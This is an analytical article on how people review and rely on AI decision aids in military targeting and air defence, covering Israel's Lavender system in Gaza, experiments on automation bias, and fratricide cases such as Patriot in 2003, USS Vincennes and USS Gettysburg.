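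Cooper said that people would always make the final decisions and that AI tools could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, DefenseScoop reported. He did not say how long people spent on each decision. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance in the war. Outsiders therefore know how many targets US forces struck, but not how many people reviewed them or for how long.

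### Lavender in Gaza

More is known about how long reviewers took in Gaza, because some of them talked to journalists. Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI tools for generating targets.

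According to these officers, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns the characteristics of known members and looks for them in everyone else. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for example, can raise a person's rating. Officers set the rating at which a person becomes a possible target. A related tool called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings as targets instead of people.

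Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak. The total rose and fell as the army moved the threshold. B. said that on days when targets ran out, the army attacked people with lower ratings.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The 90% figure is the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged, which a reviewer needs to know and many accuracy claims don't provide. If the rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people killed.

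The true number of errors may have been higher. Lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, so a result from one threshold does not apply to a lower one. The result also depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants.

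The figure of 20 seconds comes from B., who said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". The check was to make sure that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. It could not catch a man whom Lavender had marked wrongly. B. said that most errors were of this kind and happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The 20 seconds covered only B.'s check of whether the name was right, and a separate examination of the expected civilian harm followed before any bombing.

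B. did dozens of these checks a day, and sixty would take only 20 minutes. B. surely had other duties, but the number of checks does not explain why each one was so short. The officers gave other reasons. B. said that staff made fuller checks at first and stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. Another officer argued that verifying a target was worth an intelligence officer's time only if the suspect was a senior commander, and accepted that some strikes on junior suspects would hit the wrong people.

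### The dispute over the account

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected the account in a reply to the Guardian in April 2024. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. According to a longer IDF statement (2024), last updated in October 2026, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must weigh the expected civilian harm case by case before deciding on the strike.

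The IDF is the only party to the dispute that could check the records of every review, but its statements describe what the procedures require and give no figures for how long reviews lasted or how many suggestions analysts rejected. The IDF also denies using predictive software, which is hard to reconcile with footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. In the lecture, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranks them, with a threshold for attack. The officer also insisted that people make the decisions.

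Abraham's sources could describe what they and their colleagues did, but not what every unit did. They also disagree about dates. Some said the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, while an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two. If both are right, the two periods barely overlapped. Later retellings omit such details. For example, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up from the same month, attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in the plural.

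The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war, and that they took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but the army reduced this to one. The Post's investigation drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

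The investigation also supports part of Abraham's account. One person told the Post that at certain times staff had to confirm only that the target was male. This person thought it acceptable in wartime to cut the checking in half, but said "then they sometimes cut all the work". A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all.

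*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's investigation as evidence that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". The investigation supports only a weaker claim, that 20 seconds was not the rule everywhere, and it also shows that some reviews were about as cursory as B. described.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the IDF is mostly explaining how its tools and procedures are meant to work, while the officers are mostly explaining how people used them under pressure. Elliott also tries to test the official account against the IDF's announced figure of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time, based on an estimate that at most 50 served the command responsible for Gaza, and finds careful review at that pace implausible.

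Ten lawyers handling 36 targets an hour would have almost 17 minutes for each, which is hurried but much longer than 20 seconds. A former military lawyer named Cox raised a different objection in a reply to the article. Cox argued that armies do not require a lawyer to review every target, so a shortage of lawyers does not prove that anyone skipped a required step. Elliott also accepts that the army had probably validated some of the targets before the war.

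The Post's staffing figure is a better guide to how much time the soldiers had. If 100 of the 300 soldiers were on duty at any time and did nothing else, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about eight days. They did have other work, and the list kept changing. But the army could have properly checked each name by taking a few weeks, or by attacking fewer people.

Outsiders cannot determine how many strikes followed a check of a few seconds. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that, in the first weeks of the war, some officers approved some junior suspects as targets after confirming little more than their sex, and that at least some of their superiors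 allowed it.

### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of these systems reply that faster processing gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS, which quotes Cukor, concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. The IDF likewise says its tools help analysts concentrate on the relevant information.

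Cukor's percentages are a rough spoken estimate. By that estimate, a target that needs ten hours of work gets 18 minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, the analyst could spend the full ten hours on judgement, or could spend 18 minutes on each of 33 targets and give none of them more thought than before. Some of the collecting may also have been useful as a check, since an analyst who has to find an image is more likely to notice its date.

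The reply is strongest when the deadline is fixed. If a mobile missile launcher will drive away in 20 minutes and collecting the data takes 15, the operator has five minutes to decide. Software that collects the data in two minutes leaves 18. The operator can spend all 18 on this launcher unless someone assigns another target.

Someone at a headquarters usually has time to review a target. According to the Post, Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, boasted in 2023 that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day. Giving each target the same human attention as before would have taken roughly 700 times as much review time. B. described constant demands for more targets, which would have used up any time that Lavender saved. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that AI was "a game-changer" for pace but not, in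 his view, for quality.

Saving time can also mean replacing a check with a less accurate one. One soldier described to the Post an order to estimate how many civilians remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and compared the result with the district's usual population. If it put a building's occupancy at 25% or less, it showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. The soldier said that without AI, the army might have telephoned residents to ask whether they were at home, which would have been more accurate but much slower.

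## Experiments on trusting and distrusting machine advice

An operator who sees a green light over a building can accept it, doubt it or look for more evidence. Psychologists have studied this choice since the 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and more recently with soldiers. They distinguish two errors caused by relying too much on a machine. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as firing at an airliner because software has labelled it hostile. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it. Some Central Command staff reportedly made this second error in the case of the school in Minab, when Maven did not flag the intelligence as old.

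Automation bias can lead to both errors. Algorithm aversion is the opposite: rejecting a machine's output when it should be believed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example of each from air defence, the US Army's overreliance on Patriot and the US Navy's fatal mistake with an Aegis system whose output was correct.

### How much trust accuracy warrants

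One wrong decision on a machine's advice does not prove automation bias, because relying on an accurate machine can be sensible even though it sometimes errs. In an invented example, an operator identifies 80% of aircraft correctly, a machine identifies 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 aircraft, they disagree on 260. The machine is right in 180 of these cases and the operator in 80. An operator who always defers to the machine will make 80 errors of commission but still identify 100 more aircraft correctly than one who ignores it. If the machine's accuracy drops to 60%, it will be right in only 120 of 440 disagreements, and always deferring to it becomes automation bias.

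In a real engagement, however, one mistake may do far more harm than the other, so an operator can reasonably hold fire even when a "hostile" label is probably right. The operator may also be able to check further before choosing, which few experiments allow.

### Why people rely too much

Researchers propose several causes, one of which is that a recommendation lets the operator skip most of the work. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, cites the psychological idea of the mind as a "cognitive miser", which solves problems in the least demanding way it can.

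Operators may also defer to a system's advice. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* argues that software output looks so certain and precise that people mistake a statistical prediction for definitive guidance. Deferring can protect an operator's conscience, an effect Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call moral buffering. An operator who kills the wrong person after following the system can share the guilt with the people who chose the system, instead of bearing it alone.

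If verifying a name takes an hour and the reviewer has a minute, the reviewer can only accept or reject the name without checking it. In a 2016 review of earlier studies, Lyell and Coiera examined how the difficulty of verification affects automation bias.

The same review found that high reliability can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, recounts that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who checks 100 outputs from a system that errs once in ten will find about ten mistakes. If the system errs once in 200, they will probably find one mistake or none, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. The officer B.'s account of how checks on Lavender's names lapsed fits this pattern.

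Automation bias can increase even as the total number of mistakes falls. Reviewers who catch half the errors of a system that is wrong 10% of the time let through 5 errors in every 100 outputs, while reviewers who catch none of the errors of a system that is wrong 1% of the time let through only 1. But the second arrangement becomes dangerous when conditions change. If fog raises that system's error rate to 20%, all 20 errors get through because nobody is checking any more.

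### Early laboratory work

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in which volunteers performed a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These volunteers did worse at monitoring than those without the aid, because they missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

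Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied this research in 2004 to military decision aids that people use under time pressure. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a simulation in which operators supervised several Tomahawk missiles at once. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, even though the operators only gave high-level instructions. In another test, military personnel compared two displays for assigning missiles to missions. They said the detailed display created too much work, while the simpler one, which used a search algorithm, did not tell them enough to understand the problem fully.

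### Nine countries and a little knowledge

These early studies mostly used small samples. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

Participants matched the features of an aircraft in a picture to a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described this adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the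 advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching rose from 20% among people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, and people who know a lot recognise its limits.

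The data support the rise in this curve better than the fall. The index runs from 0 to 1, and about three quarters of the participants scored below 0.31. According to the published coefficients, the curve peaks at about 0.42 and falls to 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest score in the sample, 0.86, the curve is at about 19%, close to the figure for beginners. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI completely correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts.

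Switching is also not the same as automation bias, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Horowitz and Kahn separated good switches from bad ones. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This rise is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps.

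Other results fit the idea that people rely on advice when they cannot easily check it. People switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who got every practice round wrong switched over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Both patterns may be sensible, because someone who cannot identify an aircraft has good reason to consider advice from a system that might be able to.

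Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with above-average trust in AI switched their answers much more often when told the algorithm had been extensively tested. This information made little difference to people who trusted AI less.

### The West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn had assumed that the public would perform such a task much as military personnel would. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 by giving the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

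The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Kahn and colleagues counted switching to a wrong answer as automation bias, and not switching after correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
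| Followed wrong advice, as a share of easy rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The second and third rows describe the same kind of error. The 3.9% and 9.0% are calculated over all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a regression, a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The regression covers only rounds with wrong advice, roughly half of the total, so its rates are about twice as high. These higher figures are more useful to a commander because they estimate how often an operator will follow the AI when it is wrong. They are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets.

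Even the higher figures understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer. In some of those rounds the participant's first answer was already wrong, and the AI agreed with it. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, the cadets gave up a right answer about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the civilians about 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

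The gap between the groups is large, but its cause is uncertain. The task had only two possible answers, so a score of 52% in the practice rounds is barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing loses little by following an adviser, especially one that the researchers have described as extensively tested. The cadets could read the aircraft's features well enough to have a reason to resist the advice. A difference remains in the regression meant to adjust for skill, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of it.

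Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets who volunteered may differ from the rest. Timing also complicates the comparison, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first point is persuasive for skill at the task, but less so for willingness to take a machine's advice, which may well have changed after people used chatbots that make things up.

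The figure of about 45% for algorithm aversion needs even more caution. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. They acknowledge that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. A more basic problem is that the published total of 516 easy rounds with AI advice appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, one would expect about 524 easy rounds with advice of any kind. A cadet who was right, heard that the AI agreed and changed nothing would then count as averse to algorithms.

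If about half the advice was right, the cadets kept their first answer in nearly 90% of the rounds with right advice. They scored 77% in practice, so in most of those rounds their first answer was probably already right. The civilians made more mistakes in practice, so more of their 45% may have been real rejections of good advice. The two groups may therefore have responded differently to correct advice that contradicted their first answer, even though their rates were nearly identical.

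Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. The description hardly affected the civilians. The researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, regardless of the description, and gave participants no feedback once the practice rounds ended, so the cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that they could not check. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that their trust was better calibrated, but an operator who relied on a supplier's claims in the same way could easily trust the wrong system.

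The experiment could not measure errors of omission either, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Some of the staff at Central Command reportedly made that kind of error. Participants also had no superior waiting for an answer and no queue of further targets, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

### Labels on a gunsight

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran an experiment that more closely resembled a decision to fire. They tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, who each watched 12 short video clips while playing a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, and the gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Half of the clips showed a person with a rifle or a camera, and the other half showed a person with a gun or a phone. On-screen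 text, imitating the output of image-recognition software, labelled the scene correctly, labelled it wrongly or was absent.

The labels had no significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the first 54 trainees had seen the scene too clearly to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. The share of right decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no significant difference.

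The object the person held mattered much more. In the researchers' model, trainees given clear footage and a wrong label had a 94% chance of deciding correctly when someone in military clothing held a rifle, but only a 32% chance when the same person held a camera. About two thirds of the trainees would therefore have shot the person with the camera. The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in war. The paper also reports that trainees tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

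In these clips, trainees who believed a correct label would have avoided shooting the person with the camera. But wrong labels were as common as correct ones, so trainees had little reason to believe any of them. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake. They would take longer to stop trusting software that is usually right, and it might mislead them more when it failed.

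Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that both the hopes and the fears about such labels may be premature, at least in simple situations where people trust their own eyes. The small sample limits even that conclusion. In the blurred clips with a rifle, the estimated chance of a right decision was 90% with a correct label and 70% with no label, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some trainees found the 20-second clips slow, and trainees might have relied on the labels more if they had had less time to look. Most trainees felt sure of their decisions even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage.

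### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets have little experience of command. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed more senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In this conjoint experiment, the officers judged invented systems whose features varied at random, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected their judgments.

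The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control over it and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

The survey results show that officers have considered views about which systems deserve trust, but not how they would treat a particular recommendation. The survey measured attitudes, and its questions were about strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, rather than individual engagements. An officer who sincerely prefers human control can still approve a list of targets too quickly when tired.

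### Approving strikes on human or machine advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the largest study with military personnel and the one closest to the work of targeting staff. Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments.

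In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his co-authors found no evidence of automation bias. Schneier on Security reprinted the paper's abstract in a blog post, *AI for Military Support* (2026). A commenter there who had studied the full paper wrote that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

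Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical writers have repeated the fear of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. Sharkey's case against having a person approve a single machine proposal depends partly on that fear. The Israeli result seriously challenges any claim that soldiers automatically favour a machine over a person. But Sharkey's worry is that people won't look past a single answer, which could happen whether the answer comes from software or a human analyst.

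Participants who prefer human advice may still trust either source too much or too little. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of the targets proposed by human analysts and 70% of those proposed by software, but only half of the targets from each source are valid. The reviewers are more sceptical of the software, yet they still approve too many of its targets. To detect automation bias in the full sense, an experiment has to compare people's decisions with the truth about each target, as the aircraft experiments did.

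The Israeli findings also seem to clash with B.'s account of approving Lavender's suggestions after 20 seconds. Another commenter on Schneier on Security raised one possible reason, that people may behave more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Shereshevsky also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Another explanation is that experiments on individual judgement leave out the orders soldiers work under. In Gaza, according to the officers, those orders allowed staff to skip checks on the names Lavender produced. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officers write procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm too much, the fault lies with those senior officers, and the operator need not be biased. Such an operator could distrust the software and still approve the target. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced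 military technologies*, describes something similar among American officers, who may approve the use of systems they distrust.

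## Crews supervising automated air defences

An air-defence crew may watch its screens for weeks without firing, then have seconds to judge a single track, whereas volunteers in an experiment make a series of decisions within minutes and know that each one counts. Official inquiries have examined several cases in which air-defence crews shot down an airliner or one of their own side's aircraft.

### Supervisory control

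Under supervisory control, a machine does the task while a person sets its goals, watches for faults and steps in when they occur. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how air defence came to work this way. Early gun crews found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. As missiles replaced guns, computers began to share tracks between units and then to recommend which unit should engage which target. Patriot, which the US Army introduced in the early 1980s, put this decision-making logic into the weapon.

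Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. The two modes are adjacent on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, but they give the operator very different jobs. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft and airliners also fly, and its automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

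### Attention, skill and rare faults

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air-defence branch, described the operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how a crew could be alert during that minute.

Psychologists have known since the 1940s how hard it is to keep watching for a rare signal. Norman Mackworth, who studied British radar operators, had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. An air-defence operator's watch lasts much longer and may pass without any signal.

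An operator whose attention has drifted also has to work out what is happening in the airspace before deciding anything. People who have been outside the control loop notice an abnormal event later, and take longer to act on it, than people who have been running the system themselves. Hawley thinks Vane's minute of panic was the crew rushing to catch up.

Operators also lose skill, because the machine does most of the work that would keep them in practice. Suppose a system mislabels one track in 10,000, and an operator sees 100 tracks per shift and works 360 shifts in a two-year posting. The operator will meet three or four mislabelled tracks on average. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, about 70% of operators will finish the posting without meeting any. Simulators can supply the missing practice, but only for faults the instructors have thought of.

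Designers usually automate the situations they can foresee and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the strangest cases with the least practice and often the least time. Hawley concludes that it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He would still keep the automatic mode. A crew that insists on examining each ballistic missile may be overwhelmed if many arrive together.

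### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

On 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot battery guarding the base classified the second jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen aboard. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

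US investigators concluded that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query, was probably not working. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, recounts in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that the Royal Air Force's inquiry also criticised Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, the crew's training and the lack of communications equipment, which cut the crew off from the wider air picture. He points out that nobody expected such missiles in the area and that a deliberate pause might have exposed the mistake. But if the aircraft had really been an anti-radiation missile, it would have been heading for the crew's own radar during that pause.

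After this, some units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave commanders a chance to check the target again. The next accident began when Patriot indicated a ballistic missile and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

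In 2007, Hawley wrote that Patriot had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In his 2017 account, radar interference produced a track where there was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker, finding nothing there, picked up the F/A-18 instead. If so, the crew may not have known that the jet was in danger, and would not have thought to check its identity. The director had given human approval without realising it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the interceptor in flight, a judgement Hawley attributes to hindsight.

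US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Errors therefore made up 18% of engagements, though 11 is too few for a reliable estimate, and the figure leaves out the friendly aircraft that flew past safely.

In 2004, Vane asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory how the branch had reached this point. The team read the inquiry papers, interviewed staff and watched crews train. They found that earlier tests had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. The Army had instead encouraged crews to react quickly and to trust the system "without question". It trained them in fixed drills and often put inexperienced people in key posts. The Army's own board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

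Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto fully automated". The operators can still stop a launch, but they do not know enough to recognise when they should, so they usually do not override the system.

Hawley has a personal stake in this explanation, because he warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. The board's criticism of the training supports him. It is harder to show that the crew that shot down the Tornado suffered from automation bias, because even a sceptical crew could have checked very little in ten seconds without proper communications. In the second case, the tactical director's mistake was about what the order would do, not whether to believe the label.

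### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser had Aegis, a system that links a ship's radar, displays and weapons. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recordings with what the crew had reported. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route, but near the end of the encounter, members of the crew told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and got no reply.

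The Navy's report does not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. The system's data were accurate and fitted an airliner, but it could not distinguish one type of aircraft from another, so people had to make that judgement. It recorded a transponder code of a kind that both airliners and military aircraft use. An operator also reported a second, purely military code associated with F-14s, but the recordings contained no such reply from the airliner. Investigators thought that the operator had left the query marker on Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft, and had picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

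Fogarty's team attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and "scenario fulfillment". Once the crew had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, some of them unconsciously interpreted later information to fit an attack. The equipment made this easier because the large displays did not show altitude. An operator had to read it from a small screen and compare successive figures to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

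Later analysts have suggested that a change of track number was a further cause. The computer network had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to a US aircraft that was descending elsewhere. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received data on the US aircraft instead of the airliner.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same airliner and judged that it was not a threat. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gun battle, but his judgement shows that the available evidence could lead to the right conclusion. The investigation still found that the captain of the Vincennes had acted prudently, given what his crew told him.

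### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air-defence crews were expecting retaliation.

In its 2021 final report, Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board traced the mistake to the mobile launcher's alignment. The crew had moved the launcher without correctly resetting its north reference, which left an error of 107 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the launcher, but the operator's display showed it to the west-south-west. An aircraft climbing away from the airport therefore looked like one approaching Tehran.

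An alignment error of this kind rotates the whole picture around the launcher without distorting it. The target still moves smoothly, at the right height and speed, so the track itself looks normal. The operator could have found the fault by comparing the display with another radar's, or by noticing that the airport's traffic seemed to come from the wrong place.

The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Procedure required him to hold fire unless he had permission. He launched the first missile about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft, and another about half a minute later. Soon after the disaster, a Revolutionary Guard commander said the operator had only ten seconds to decide. That may describe the last stage of the decision, but the roughly 45 seconds before the first launch included his attempt to get clearance.

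The board belonged to Iran, whose forces had fired, and it depended on the military for its account of the launcher. A Canadian government team that reviewed the evidence in 2021 found no sign of premeditation but considered Iran's explanation incomplete. It also blamed senior officials, who had hours to consider whether to close the airspace but kept it open to airliners while expecting an attack.

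### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Everyone survived. The Gettysburg targeted a third jet but did not fire, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts, drawing on the Navy's 152-page investigation. The Navy published the investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out.

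The Gettysburg ran air and missile defence for the whole carrier group, which had spent hours defending itself against drones and cruise missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. By Shukla's timeline, the cruiser detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 and announced an engagement a minute later. The investigation puts the launches at 23:25 to 23:26. The leading jet was flying low and slowing to land, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft were back on board. Their system had tagged the jets as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

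IFF and Link 16, a data network through which friendly units share their positions, should have prevented the shootdown. Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's logs recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day in the preceding week, and five more in the last five hours, which the crew did not report to the carrier group. The watch team on duty did not know that IFF was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

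A missing identification friend or foe (IFF) reply can mean an enemy or a fault. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 tracks are friendly and 100 are hostile, and that hostile ones never reply. If IFF misses 1% of friendly aircraft, 109 tracks will show no reply, of which 9, or about 8%, will be friendly. If it misses 30%, 370 tracks will show no reply, of which 270, or 73%, will be friendly. A track with no reply looks the same on the screen in both cases, so an operator who doesn't know about the fault will treat it as probably hostile when it is probably friendly.

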